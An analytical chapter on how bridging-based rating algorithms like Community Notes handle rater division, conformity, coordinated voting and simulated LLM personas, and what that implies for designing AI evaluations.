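Raters have to disagree enough for a model to tell who usually opposes whom, but not so much that nothing can win support from both sides. The model also has to represent what they disagree about. Community Notes places every rater on a single line, and recent work on its ratings suggests that this misses a second dispute, possibly about trust in institutions.

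### When raters barely divide

Bridging discounts support that a shared viewpoint can explain. If the model places every rater close to zero, a shared viewpoint can explain almost none of the support, so almost none is discounted. The table returns to the note that ten raters from one side all found helpful, and shows how its score changes as the raters' estimated positions move towards zero, with μ at 0.50 and no differences in leniency.

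| Raters' distance from zero | Score if all ten are on one side | Score if five are on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

In the last row, the score is just (average rating − 0.50) / 1.15, so it ranks notes exactly as a plain average would.

This does no harm if the raters really do agree. It can do harm if they are divided but there is too little data to detect it, because regularisation pulls the estimated positions of people with few ratings towards zero. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos measured how clearly Community Notes raters form two camps, using a coefficient for which values above 0.555 indicate two separate peaks. It was 0.38 for all raters, 0.60 for those with at least 50 ratings, and 0.64 for those with at least 100. People who rate only a few AI answers would therefore look like moderates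 whatever their politics, and ten partisans from one side could look like a politically mixed group.

When raters rarely disagree, the line the model draws between them is also unstable. If four people agree on 19 notes and one of them dissents on the twentieth, the only division in the ratings is that person against the other three. The line would have been different if the stray rating had come from someone else.

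The method will even find lines of disagreement in noise. Andreou and Sirivianos shuffled the ratings so that they no longer reflected anyone's views, then fitted a model with two lines. It predicted held-back ratings no better than a model with no lines, yet each line still accounted for half of the variation in the notes' positions. A line is therefore evidence that the raters are divided only if it helps predict held-back ratings.

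### When raters divide on everything

At the other extreme, suppose an accurate note corrects a post that side B likes. Everyone on side A finds the note helpful. On side B, some people reject it out of loyalty and the rest judge it on its accuracy. The two sides have equal numbers of raters, at 0.71 and −0.71.

| Share of side B voting out of loyalty | Approval on side A | Approval on side B | Score |
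|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| 20% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If side A also votes out of loyalty, a false note attacking side B will get the same ratings as the accurate note in the last row, and the same score of zero. The score then contains no information about accuracy. The method needs at least some raters who will vote against their own side.

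How often that happens varies by subject. Andreou and Sirivianos used keywords to sort about a fifth of Community Notes into ten topics. X had published 27.2% of the notes about scams and fraud and 22.2% of those about cryptocurrency, but only 7.4% of those about elections, 6.7% about immigration and 6.3% about Israel and Gaza. Notes on immigration were on average twice as far from neutral as notes on scams.

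Division among raters can also change over time, perhaps because of the scoring rule. Bertani and colleagues compared contributors' behaviour before and after Community Notes adopted bridging in 2022. Their measure of how neatly contributors split into two opposing groups fell from 0.74 to 0.65, but contributors became more negative about one another's notes, with the share of negative interactions rising from 0.32 to 0.39. People may have adapted to a rule that no longer rewarded one-sided support, although the study can't rule out the effect of other changes on the platform. Fewer notes received a verdict under the bridging rule than under the old majority rule, which Bertani and colleagues describe as trading coverage for broader agreement.

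### A second line of disagreement

According to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, X's engineers originally placed raters and notes on a single line to avoid overfitting, and expected to add more lines as the number of contributors grew. A second line had barely improved predictions in the small Birdwatch dataset. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the basic model with two lines, giving each rater and note a position on both. They used a far larger dataset from June 2026, with 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes by 1.07 million people.

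To see how many lines were useful, they hid 2% of the ratings and measured the typical error in predicting them, on the scale from 0 to 1. The error was 0.377 without any lines, 0.309 with one, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three. The second line reduced the error by about a quarter as much as the first, and the third barely reduced it. This comparison used a smaller set of ratings from July because X had by then replaced the June data, but two lines also did better than one in an earlier run on the June ratings.

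The first line seems to separate left from right. Notes about COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine are furthest from neutral on the second line, so Andreou and Sirivianos interpret it as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. But the second line may only separate topics. Someone who mostly rates notes about vaccines might get an unusual position on it just because of what they read.

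They tested this by removing all the COVID-19 and Ukraine notes and estimating raters' positions from eight other topics. They then fixed those positions, used half of the ratings on each removed topic to place its notes, and predicted the other half. On COVID-19 notes, the first line reduced the error from 0.384 to 0.335, and the second reduced it further, to 0.271. The second line also helped more than the first on Ukraine notes. When they shuffled raters' positions on the second line, the improvement disappeared.

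So how people rate notes about guns or climate helps predict how they will rate notes about vaccines, beyond what their left-right position predicts. A line that only reflected subject matter couldn't improve the prediction, because the model had no ratings of vaccine notes from those raters.

There is good evidence that the second line reflects something other than left and right. Institutional trust is a plausible guess, but the test doesn't establish it. Nobody asked the raters how much they trust institutions, and the second line from the eight topics resembled the original second line only weakly (a correlation of 0.26). Part of the second line may reflect region or language, or a difference between moderates and people at either end of the left-right line.

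### What one line does with such notes

Andreou and Sirivianos took the 20% of notes that divided raters least on the left-right line, kept those with at least 100 ratings, and sorted them by how far they were from neutral on the second line. X had published 71.5% of the notes in the fifth closest to neutral and 11.7% of those in the fifth furthest from it. The minimum matters because notes that divide raters on the second line also get fewer ratings. Without it, the shares were 45.8% and 2.7%.

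A small example shows what a single line can't represent. Divide raters into four equal groups by politics and by trust in institutions.

| | Left, trusting | Left, distrustful | Right, trusting | Right, distrustful | Average on the left | Average on the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Note 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Note 1 might cite a health agency on vaccine safety. In both parties, people who trust the agency find the note helpful and people who distrust it don't. Note 2 is mediocre, and everybody rates it somewhat helpful. A model that places notes only on a left-right line gives both notes the same position and the same middling score.

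Similarly, in the real data, the single-line model scored the notes that divided raters along the second line as less divisive than average, with a mean distance from neutral of 0.24, compared with 0.41 for all notes with at least 50 ratings. It also gave them lower helpfulness scores. It thus scored them like notes that nobody much liked, although people at one end of the second line did like them.

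Using two lines would not necessarily have led X to publish these notes. The two-line model gave them equally low scores, because the score is the approval left after viewpoint is removed, and Note 1 has no more of that than Note 2. Some of the real notes may also have been poor. The second line adds a record of who supports the note, and somebody has to decide how to use it. Requiring agreement across both lines would be stricter than the present rule. Accepting agreement across either line would publish Note 1, but it would also publish notes that people on the left like and people on the right don't, provided that trust makes no difference to their ratings. Under the current rule, X publishes only 0.45% of notes that split raters on the left-right line but not on the second.

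Some subjects need only the left-right axis. Notes about immigration, elections and guns varied almost entirely along it, while notes about Ukraine and about Israel and Gaza varied roughly as much along the second axis.

### Does the line match politics in other countries?

The ratings alone don't show what the two ends of the line represent, so Goyal and colleagues caution against reading the ends as named political camps. Interpreting the line requires comparing it with outside information.

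Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, did this for 13 countries, including the United States, Japan, Brazil, Germany and Israel. X doesn't link contributors to their accounts, so the researchers estimated the politics of the people whose posts had received notes instead of the raters' politics. They based these estimates on which members of parliament each person followed, and used an expert survey of parties to place people on a left-right scale and a scale of hostility towards elites. If the inferred line is political, notes on left-wing people's posts should mostly fall on one side of zero and notes on right-wing people's posts on the other.

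In the United States, about 95% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress were on one side, and about 95% of those on posts by Democratic members were on the other. For all 13 countries, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti measured how well an account's position on its country's main political divide predicted the side its notes fell on. The average score was 0.81, on a scale where guessing would score 0.50 and perfect prediction 1.00.

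The main divide differed between countries. In France, the left-right scale predicted a note's side much better than attitudes towards elites did (0.79 against 0.59). In Argentina, attitudes towards elites predicted it better (0.86 against 0.68). This fits the finding of a second line. A model with only one line will find the biggest dispute it can, and may blend two disputes if both matter. This helps anyone evaluating AI answers in a country whose politics they don't know well, but they would still need outside information to identify which dispute the model had found.

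The check was indirect, since it used the people who wrote the posts rather than the raters, and it covered only posts that were still online. It still shows that the line is more than a statistical accident.

### Elections and the Los Angeles vote count

If the line captures a country's main political divide, a rule that requires agreement across it will work least well on whatever brings out that divide. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared notes about four elections with all notes in the same country, covering the period from a month before each vote to a week after.

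| Election | Election notes that reached Helpful | All notes that reached Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By comparison, 39% of notes reporting scams, fraud and impersonation reached Helpful status. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti argue that the rule leaves the most polarising content unresolved whether or not the notes are factual. They add that X partly controls how much is left unresolved, because it set the threshold and the five-to-one ratio of penalties. However, they didn't check whether the election notes were accurate, so worse notes during elections could explain some of the gap.

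A case from Los Angeles helps to fill that gap. The city held a mayoral primary on 2 June 2026, and posts soon spread on X claiming that an update of 24,000 ballots had contained no votes for Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, the disinformation researcher Renée DiResta (2026) explains that the Associated Press's automated feed added the new votes for one group of candidates first, and those for the group that included Pratt sixty seconds later. Somebody took a screenshot in between. Over the two steps, Pratt gained 21,870 votes, more than either of his main rivals.

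Anyone could check this against the county's records. A federal prosecutor appointed under President Trump reviewed them and called the claim false. DiResta found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim, and X showed none of the notes. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes correctly said that the claim was wrong, and many cited the official results.

A shortage of raters doesn't seem to explain it. A dashboard that separates notes with too few ratings from notes whose raters are deadlocked classified nearly all of these as deadlocked. DiResta concludes that a faction with a strong motive to believe something can block a basic factual correction, and that the system measures something narrower than whether a claim is true.

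This is one case, and it drew attention because the system failed. DiResta doesn't report how each side rated the notes, so the veto is an inference, though a reasonable one. Her data also end on 10 June. Still, the case shows that raters don't always agree, even when the evidence is clear and easy to find.

### Failing to agree is not evidence of error

A few of the false notes in Los Angeles relied on X's chatbot, such as one that read "Grok says the post is correct." Raters marked these Not Helpful, a verdict that requires agreement among raters. The accurate notes remained without a verdict. A score that records both as "not accepted" doesn't distinguish notes that raters rejected from notes they never agreed on.

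We learn more from a note's failure to win agreement when good notes usually win it. Suppose half the notes on a heated subject are accurate, and 8% of the accurate ones and 2% of the inaccurate ones win agreement. Learning that a note failed lowers the chance that it is accurate only from 50% to 48%. On a calmer subject, where 80% of accurate notes and 5% of inaccurate ones win agreement, a failure lowers the chance from 50% to 17%.

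*Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) points out that a note can also lack a verdict because its raters were too few or too alike. This can make publication rates misleading. X published 7.8% of notes in Greek, compared with 10.9% of all notes, but the Greek notes typically had about half as many ratings. When Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for this, the Greek figure rose to 11.7%.

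The items that win agreement also cover a biased sample of subjects. *Community Notes*, the comparison across languages, points out that bridging doesn't correct for what it leaves out. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* argues that bridging can suppress corrections of politically sensitive claims even when the facts are clear.

The same thing would happen to an AI developer who trained only on answers that both sides approved. The training set would contain many answers about online scams and few about immigration, so the model's behaviour on immigration would depend on what it had learned elsewhere. Keeping three labels is safer: both sides approve, both sides disapprove, and no agreement. For factual questions in the last group, the developer needs experts or primary records. For questions of value, the best available answer may be one that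 neither side likes much.

### One axis or a separate division for each issue?

AI evaluations cover many subjects, so the choice of axis matters even more than it does for a fact-checking system. Stray and colleagues analysed the positions that PARETO's participants took on the 20 political issues. Participants differed most along a liberal-to-conservative axis, but they differed almost as much along a second axis, and their opinions on labour unions and the death penalty followed the second axis more closely.

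The size of that second direction is weaker evidence than it seems. Each participant stated a position on only four of the 20 issues, so 80% of the table was empty, and Andreou and Sirivianos's shuffled ratings show that a second direction can look large even when it is meaningless. Participants who took a liberal position on one issue also tended to take liberal positions on others. But however many directions there are, most participants mixed liberal and conservative positions, so a party label would get at least one position wrong for many of them.

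Asking raters where they stand on the issue itself avoids this error, and it works even when they judge too few answers for a model to infer their viewpoints. Inferring viewpoints from their ratings is still useful when nobody knows beforehand what the dispute will be.

With either approach, one division may not be enough. For example, supporters and opponents of vaccine mandates might each split over whether an answer should rely on official statistics. An evaluator can look for such splits by asking raters a few background questions, such as about trust in institutions, religion and region, and checking whether any of these predicts approval among raters on the same side.

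A survey of ordinary size can detect only large splits. If a side has 93 raters, roughly PARETO's number for each kind of answer on an issue, dividing it in half leaves about 46 in each group. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.30, the two groups' averages must differ by about 0.12 for the evaluator to distinguish the gap from chance. Testing a dozen background questions would also turn up some gaps of that size by luck, so the evaluator needs to confirm any gap with new raters.

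An evaluator who has only ratings can copy the tests from *Two Fault Lines* by hiding some ratings, checking whether two lines predict them better than one, and repeating the test on shuffled data. Hiding ratings is important because a model can closely fit the ratings it learned from without showing how many ways people disagree. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* gave each rater and note 200 latent positions to measure how similar raters were, and its model reproduced the ratings it had learned from almost perfectly. That suited the paper's purpose, but it doesn't mean that people disagree in 200 ways.

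### The cost of another axis

Each extra line adds one number to estimate for every rater and every item. In the evaluation sketched earlier, 500 people each judge 40 of 1,000 answers, which gives 20,000 ratings. A model with one line has to estimate about 3,000 numbers, so it has 6.7 ratings per number. Adding a second line reduces this to 4.4 ratings per number. PARETO has 29,736 approval ratings from 7,434 people on 1,600 answers, and a model with two lines would have to estimate about 27,000 numbers. With only four ratings per person, the estimates would be mostly noise.

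Asking people for their positions removes that problem, but the groups still get smaller with each division. Suppose an answer has 20 ratings and true approval of 0.60 in every group. With two groups of ten yes/no votes, the lower of the two scores averages about 0.51. If a second division creates four groups of five, the lowest score averages about 0.38. The answer will fail far more often even though it is just as acceptable as before. Real groups would also be unequal, and some combinations, such as conservatives who trust most institutions, may be hard to recruit.

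Inferring two lines also introduces another arbitrary choice, similar to that of the neutral point, because both lines can be rotated together without changing any prediction. In the four-group example, one line could run from left to right and the other from trusting to distrustful. If both were turned by 45 degrees, one line could instead run from trusting people on the left to distrustful people on the right. A rule that requires agreement across each line would then compare different people. Andreou and Sirivianos chose the rotation that makes the first line account for as much variation as possible. This convention is reasonable, but it gives no reason to think an answer ought to bridge those particular divisions.

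For most AI evaluations, the best use of a limited number of ratings is probably to divide raters once per issue, based on a direct question. A second division is worth adding when a pilot shows that it changes which AI answers pass. Pilots could start with questions about vaccines and wars, since on Community Notes the second division mattered most for notes about COVID-19, Ukraine, and Israel and Gaza.

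## What happens when raters do not judge independently?

Approval from two opposed sides is stronger evidence than approval from one, because each side can catch mistakes that the other misses. Suppose each side approves 80% of accurate answers and 20% of inaccurate ones, and half of all answers are accurate. If the sides make their mistakes independently, both approve 64% of the accurate answers and 4% of the inaccurate ones, so an answer that both approve is accurate 94% of the time. Now suppose both sides check every claim on the same website, so that they are always right or wrong together. An answer that both approve is accurate only 80% of the time, the same as if one side had rated it alone.

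### How many ratings a linked crowd is worth

Links between people on the same side do less damage, but they make a sample smaller than it looks. The usual way to measure this is the effective number of ratings, which is the number of independent ratings that would give an equally precise average:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the actual number of ratings, m is the number of people in each cluster, and r is the correlation between the ratings of two people in the same cluster. A cluster could be a group chat or the followers of one commentator. With 100 ratings in clusters of 20 and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is 100/2.9, or about 34. If 60% of the raters approve of an answer, the standard error of that figure is about 0.08, compared with 0.05 for 100 independent ratings.

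A correlation of 0.1 between raters is too weak to notice by comparing two people's votes, but its effect adds up over many pairs. If all the raters belong to one cluster with that correlation, even 1,000 ratings give less information than ten independent ones. Adding more raters helps only if they come from new clusters.

People who share a viewpoint tend to vote alike, but a bridging method already accounts for this by scoring the sides separately or estimating each rater's position. The harmful correlation between raters' votes is what remains after this adjustment.

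### Guessing the verdict

Community Notes gives its contributors a reason to guess how others will rate a note. In September 2022 it introduced Rating Impact, a score that rises when a contributor's rating matches the note's eventual status and falls when it doesn't. Newcomers need a minimum score before they can write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this rule leads people with minority views to rate as they expect the majority to.

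In their model, each rating is a compromise:

rating = w × own opinion + (1 − w) × expected verdict

If w is 0.9, a rater whose own opinion of a note is 0.20 and who expects a verdict of 0.80 reports 0.26, which is close to what they think. If w is 0.5, they report 0.50, and most of their disagreement disappears from the data. One assumption of the model is that w is lower for controversial notes, where the pressure to anticipate the result is probably greater.

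Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that when raters do not judge independently, matrix factorisation scores some notes wrongly, however many people rate them. It also places people with mild minority views on the majority's side, so the minority looks smaller than it is.

They looked for this behaviour by refitting the algorithm to each week's accumulated ratings between June 2022 and May 2023 and comparing the periods before and after 1 October 2022.

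| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Raters on the minority side of the line | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| How closely ratings followed viewpoint, among 1,202 people active in both periods (correlation) | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Posts on controversial topics whose first note reached Helpful | 6.1% | 12.6% |
| Posts on other topics whose first note reached Helpful | 6.2% | 19.9% |
| Squared error in predicting the next week's ratings | 0.093 | 0.163 |

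The minority also gave a smaller share of their ratings to controversial notes, a drop of 7.5 percentage points compared with other contributors.

All of this is consistent with conformity, but a lot else changed around the same time. Twitter relaxed its definition of "helpful", which is why success rates rose on all topics. In October it also began showing notes to all its American users, and at the end of that month Elon Musk bought the company. The larger prediction error may even be evidence against conformity, because raters who all follow an expected verdict should be easier to predict. An influx of new raters with short histories would explain the larger error at least as well.

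A comparison between old and new contributors is more convincing. Between October and the new year, people who had joined before the change moved further towards the majority than people who joined after it. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it was only 0.053, while the average minority rater had started about 0.52 from neutral. Alimohammadi and colleagues call their comparisons of controversial and other topics descriptive, and their other results should be treated with the same caution. Conformity probably happened, but it is unclear how much of the change it caused.

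Birdwatch's filter on early ratings made it harder for raters to copy each other, but they could still guess how others would rate. A developer who removes AI raters for often disagreeing with the majority would create the same incentive to guess. Research on rewarding honest reports, which Alimohammadi and colleagues review, generally recommends judging participants against something they don't determine themselves. For AI raters, this could be a few hidden test questions with undisputed answers.

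### After the verdict appears

People may also rate differently once they know the result. A note on X continues to collect ratings after it appears under a post, and X removes it if its score drops too far. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* followed 43,782 notes that had appeared by mid-2024. Of these, 13,202 (30.2%) later lost their Helpful status and disappeared. Notes on posts about politics or health were more likely to disappear, while those on posts about the economy or science were less likely to.

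The researchers compared ratings from the four hours before a note first appeared with those from the four hours after. They sorted raters by how closely their past ratings of other notes matched those of the note's writer. In the table, net support means helpful ratings minus unhelpful ones per 15 minutes.

| Change when the note appeared | Notes that stayed | Notes that disappeared |
|---|---|---|
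| Number of ratings | +17% | +90% |
| Net support from raters similar to the writer | +0.09 | +0.30 |
| Net support from raters in between | +0.07 | +0.29 |
| Net support from raters opposed to the writer | −0.01 | −0.08 |

The notes that disappeared gained more support than the ones that stayed, which would make no sense under a majority vote. Under bridging, extra support from the writer's own side adds little, but a few opposed raters can greatly reduce a note's chance of staying up. Opposed raters gave only about 8% of the ratings in these eight hours.

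To test this explanation, the researchers reran the algorithm without the ratings that similar and opposed raters gave after the notes were displayed. Scores rose substantially for the notes that had disappeared and fell slightly for the stable notes. Leaving out only the opposed raters' ratings raised the scores even more. The researchers conclude that notes disappear mainly because of partisan or strategic rating and less because of their quality.

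The rerun is weaker evidence than it seems. Removing a note's opponents from a bridging calculation will usually raise the note's score, whatever their reasons for disliking it, and the method is supposed to require their approval. Nobody checked whether the notes that disappeared were accurate. Some may have crossed the threshold because of a few lucky early ratings and would have dropped back below it anyway. Net support is a count, so it can also fall just because more opponents see the note, even if none of them has become harsher.

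One result does support the researchers' view. Opponents' net support fell clearly for notes that cited high-quality websites, which would be unexpected if they were mainly removing bad notes. But the researchers acknowledge that the data can't separate honest disagreement from bias or coordination.

In an AI evaluation, the remedy is to collect all the ratings before announcing any result, whichever explanation is right. X can't do this because its notes have to appear while a post is still spreading.

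### Groups that rate together

Some raters coordinate their votes. Bridging should be harder to manipulate this way than a majority vote, and Selvam and colleagues tested how well it resists coordination using past Community Notes data. For up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores, fewer than ten coordinated ratings would have been enough to cross the Helpful threshold. So a group can make it look as if opponents agree when they don't.

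The researchers ran these tests in simulation, without touching the live platform. They tested only the matrix factorisation, and X surrounds it with other safeguards, so 10.7% is not an estimate of how many notes a group could manipulate on X today. The safeguards include the following:

- Contributors must verify a phone number from a trusted carrier.
- X looks for groups of accounts with unusually similar rating patterns. It can drop their ratings, or recalculate the scores without them to see which notes change a lot.
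- X recalculates each note's score without the most active 0.1% of raters. If the new score is too low, the note has to gather more ratings.
- A note needs at least four helpful ratings from each side of the line.
- X asks some contributors to rate particular notes, and calculates a separate score from these requested ratings. If it differs too much from the score based on all ratings, the note doesn't appear.

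X added the last safeguard because of this research. It works because a group can choose which notes to rate but not which notes X will ask its members about. If X asked a random 1% of contributors about each note, a group would need roughly a hundred times as many accounts to have the same influence on the requested ratings. Contributors who aren't asked can still rate the note, so X doesn't lose their ratings. Most alternatives involve a trade-off. Stricter identity checks exclude some honest people, and a higher threshold delays good notes.

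AI evaluations that let anyone vote face similar risks. Selvam and colleagues cite research showing that strategic voting can inflate a model's rank on public leaderboards. The risk is much lower when an evaluator recruits a closed panel and chooses what each member rates.

### One model playing every rater

An AI developer could avoid human conformity and coordination by asking a language model to play the raters, but then every rating comes from the same model. *LLM Pluralism Evaluation*, a 2026 GitHub project by willjgriff, shows some of the consequences. The project instructed a language model to rate AI answers from 1 to 5 as eight personas in four opposing pairs: libertarian and collectivist, nationalist and globalist, religious and secularist, and technology optimist and technology sceptic.

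The first test used 18 contested questions and three AI models, with answers of at most 80 words. The score for each answer was

mean rating − λ × standard deviation of the ratings

where λ sets the penalty for disagreement. With λ at 0.5, six ratings of 3 give a score of 3.0, while three ratings of 5 and three of 1 give 2.0.

Two of the personas were useless as raters. The religious one gave about 95% of answers a 1 or a 2, and the secularist one gave about 85% a 4 or a 5, regardless of content. willjgriff left both out, so the panel represented neither side of disputes over religion, although some questions were about religion in schools and public buildings.

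The remaining personas' ratings depended heavily on the model that played them. The main results came from a Mistral model. When Llama 3.3 followed the same instructions, most personas gave nearly every answer a 4 or a 5. The two technology personas, which had disagreed only mildly under Mistral, no longer disagreed. Only the libertarian and collectivist personas still opposed each other, with a correlation of −0.66 under Mistral and −0.65 under Llama. willjgriff found that changing the rater model mattered more than rewording the personas.

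The project also compared the personas with real people. In a survey that is still recruiting, 74 participants answered questions about their values and rated some of the answers that the personas rated. After exclusions, 64 people and 572 ratings remained. The table shows how closely each group's average ratings followed those of the matching persona.

| Viewpoint | People | Correlation with the matching persona |
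|---|---|---|
| Libertarian | 11 | 0.47 |
| Nationalist | 9 | 0.41 |
| Technology sceptic | 14 | 0.36 |
| Collectivist | 20 | 0.21 |
| Globalist | 5 | 0.14 |
| Technology optimist | 5 | 0.08 |

All six correlations are positive, but none is strong, and the last two could easily be due to chance. There is too little data to judge the personas fairly. The first test produced only 54 answers, and if 572 ratings were spread evenly over those answers and six groups, each group would have fewer than two ratings per answer. Averages of so few ratings are noisy, which would lower the correlation even for a perfect persona. The personas' viewpoints were also less distinct than their names suggest, since human libertarians matched the nationalist persona (0.42) almost as well as the libertarian one.

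The personas were generally more extreme than the people. Human libertarians gave an average rating of 3.49, while the libertarian persona gave 2.24. The instructions probably explain part of this gap, since they required that persona to give a 1 or a 2 to any answer that promoted redistribution or state control. Human globalists rated answers lower than the globalist persona did (3.20 against 4.15), and lower than human libertarians and nationalists did. A score that penalises disagreement between such personas will make many answers look more divisive than they are.

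Personas may also hide factual errors by agreeing too easily. An instruction to think like a libertarian changes which values the model defends, but not the facts it has learned. If the model has learned a false statistic about crime, the libertarian and collectivist personas will probably both accept it, and their agreement will be almost no better as evidence than one persona's opinion. Using several different models should help, although models trained on much of the same text may make the same mistakes.

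Training on real ratings, as Supernotes does for its simulated jury, makes the simulated raters more like real people, but they still share a source. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested an AI judge, but their main result concerns each model's overall score and doesn't show whether the judge predicts every viewpoint group equally well. Simulated raters can cheaply screen out weak drafts, but evidence that opponents agree has to come from people.

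### Giving careful raters more weight

If some raters judge more carefully than others, a scoring method could give them more influence, but it is difficult to identify them without rewarding conformity. As an alternative to Rating Impact, Alimohammadi and colleagues suggest weighting people by how predictable their ratings are. Their method fits the usual model, measures how far each person's ratings fall from the model's predictions, and fits it again with more weight on people whose ratings were closer. A consistent member of the minority keeps their influence because the model predicts that they will disagree with the majority.

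Goyal and colleagues object that this kind of weighting rewards partisans. The model can easily predict a rater who always votes with their side, once it has estimated which side that is, or one who calls every note helpful. A careful rater whose opinions don't fit neatly on a single scale is harder to predict. Because the weight is one divided by the average squared error, a partisan with a typical error of 0.10 would count nine times as much as a careful rater with a typical error of 0.30. In data from the six months before the 2024 US election, Goyal and colleagues found that weights of this kind rose sharply with a rater's distance from the political centre.

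Alimohammadi and colleagues report that their method lowered the median error in predicting the next week's ratings by 28%, but the mean error by only 6%. We would expect this if the method mostly improved predictions for people who were already predictable. Better predictions of people's ratings don't make the notes' scores more accurate.

Goyal and colleagues instead propose quality-sensitive matrix factorisation, which adds one number per rater, qᵤ, to the standard formula:

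predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + qᵤ × iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

The new number measures how strongly a person's ratings respond to a note's quality. The standard algorithm assumes it is 1 for everyone. To estimate it for a person, the method subtracts the part of each rating that leniency and viewpoint explain, then checks whether the remainders rise and fall with the notes' scores.

Suppose two notes have scores of 0.40 and −0.40. A rater whose remainders are also 0.40 and −0.40 has a qᵤ of 1. A pure partisan has a qᵤ of 0, because viewpoint explains all of their votes and leaves remainders of zero. A rater who calls every note helpful also has a qᵤ of 0, because leniency explains all of their votes. In practice, a penalty pulls every rater's qᵤ towards 1, so a rater loses much influence only after ignoring quality many times.

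A note's score is then a weighted average of the remainders, with each rater's qᵤ as the weight. In a fit to 45 million ratings, the typical rater had almost exactly the standard weight. The weight was 0.48 or lower for the least sensitive 1% of raters and 1.45 or higher for the most sensitive 1%. It was almost uncorrelated with how partisan raters were (−0.08).

The new method needed fewer ratings than the standard algorithm to reach the same accuracy. Goyal and colleagues estimated scores for new notes from small samples of their ratings, then compared these with the scores two days later, when most of the ratings had arrived. The new method needed 26% fewer ratings to match the standard algorithm's accuracy at 40 ratings, and 40% fewer to match its accuracy at 160. On X, this would let notes appear sooner.

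However, they compared each method with its own later scores. As the researchers point out, a method that quickly settled on a biased score would also do well on this test, so they tested both methods on simulated notes of known quality. The new method's squared error was 26% lower than the standard algorithm's when 30% of the raters ignored quality, and 6% lower when none did. The 26% is probably optimistic, because the simulated bad raters behaved exactly as the method assumes bad raters do. In separate simulations of coordinated groups attacking notes, the targeted notes' scores moved 8% to 39% less under the new method than under the standard algorithm.

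Quality-sensitive weighting can still encourage some conformity. The quality scores come from the crowd, so a person gains influence by agreeing with the crowd's verdict after adjustment for viewpoint. Contributors who knew this would again have a reason to guess that verdict. Goyal and colleagues accept that any such reputation gives people an incentive to manipulate it. The extra number also can't be used to identify the right anchor.

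A more practical obstacle for most AI evaluations is that the method needs long rating histories. The split-half estimates by Goyal and colleagues agreed closely for people with at least 500 ratings, but their correlation was only 0.33 for people with 20 to 50. An evaluation that asks each person to judge 40 answers would therefore produce very rough weights. With so few ratings per person, equal weights on each side are simpler and probably just as good.

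### What an AI evaluator can control

Community Notes cannot avoid many of these problems because its contributors volunteer, choose what to rate and see the results. An evaluator who recruits raters can design the study to prevent several of these problems.

Assigning answers to raters at random has the best support. It prevents people from avoiding controversial items, as the minority on Community Notes seems to have done after Rating Impact began, and stops groups from concentrating their ratings on a target. X's decision to compare requested ratings with voluntary ones also supports this approach.

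Random assignment can also break up clusters. In the earlier example, 100 ratings from clusters of 20 were worth about 34 independent ratings. If the evaluator instead draws the 100 raters for each answer at random from 1,000 people in 50 such clusters, each rater will have only about two members of their own cluster among the other 99. The 100 ratings are then worth about 84, because people who influence one another mostly judge different answers.

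Evaluators also have good reason to hide the tallies from raters. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite studies in which people who saw early public feedback followed the trend, so later ratings repeated earlier errors. The changes after notes appear on X are weaker evidence, because displaying a note also affects who rates it. Hiding tallies takes almost no effort, but the evaluator also has to hide other hints about the result, such as the order of a ranked list. Even then, raters may try to guess the majority's view if their pay depends on agreeing with it.

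The evidence for blind rating, where raters don't know which model or company wrote an answer, is less direct. Some contributors on X object to any use of AI in notes, but it is unclear how much this affects their ratings. PARETO and the Supernotes experiment both hid the source, so opinions about particular companies are unlikely to have affected their results much. Raters may still recognise a model by its style or because the answer includes its name. An evaluator can remove such mentions and ask raters afterwards to guess which model wrote each answer. If they guess much better than chance, the rating wasn't really blind.

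Verifying participants' identities limits how many votes one person can cast. Selvam and colleagues estimate that obtaining and maintaining accounts is by far the largest expense for anyone trying to manipulate a note, which supports identity checks as a deterrent. But these checks don't show whether verified people judge independently. Participants on opposite sides of an issue could all ask the same chatbot what to answer. To look for this, an evaluator could include a few answers with errors that popular chatbots tend to miss, and see whether both sides miss them too.
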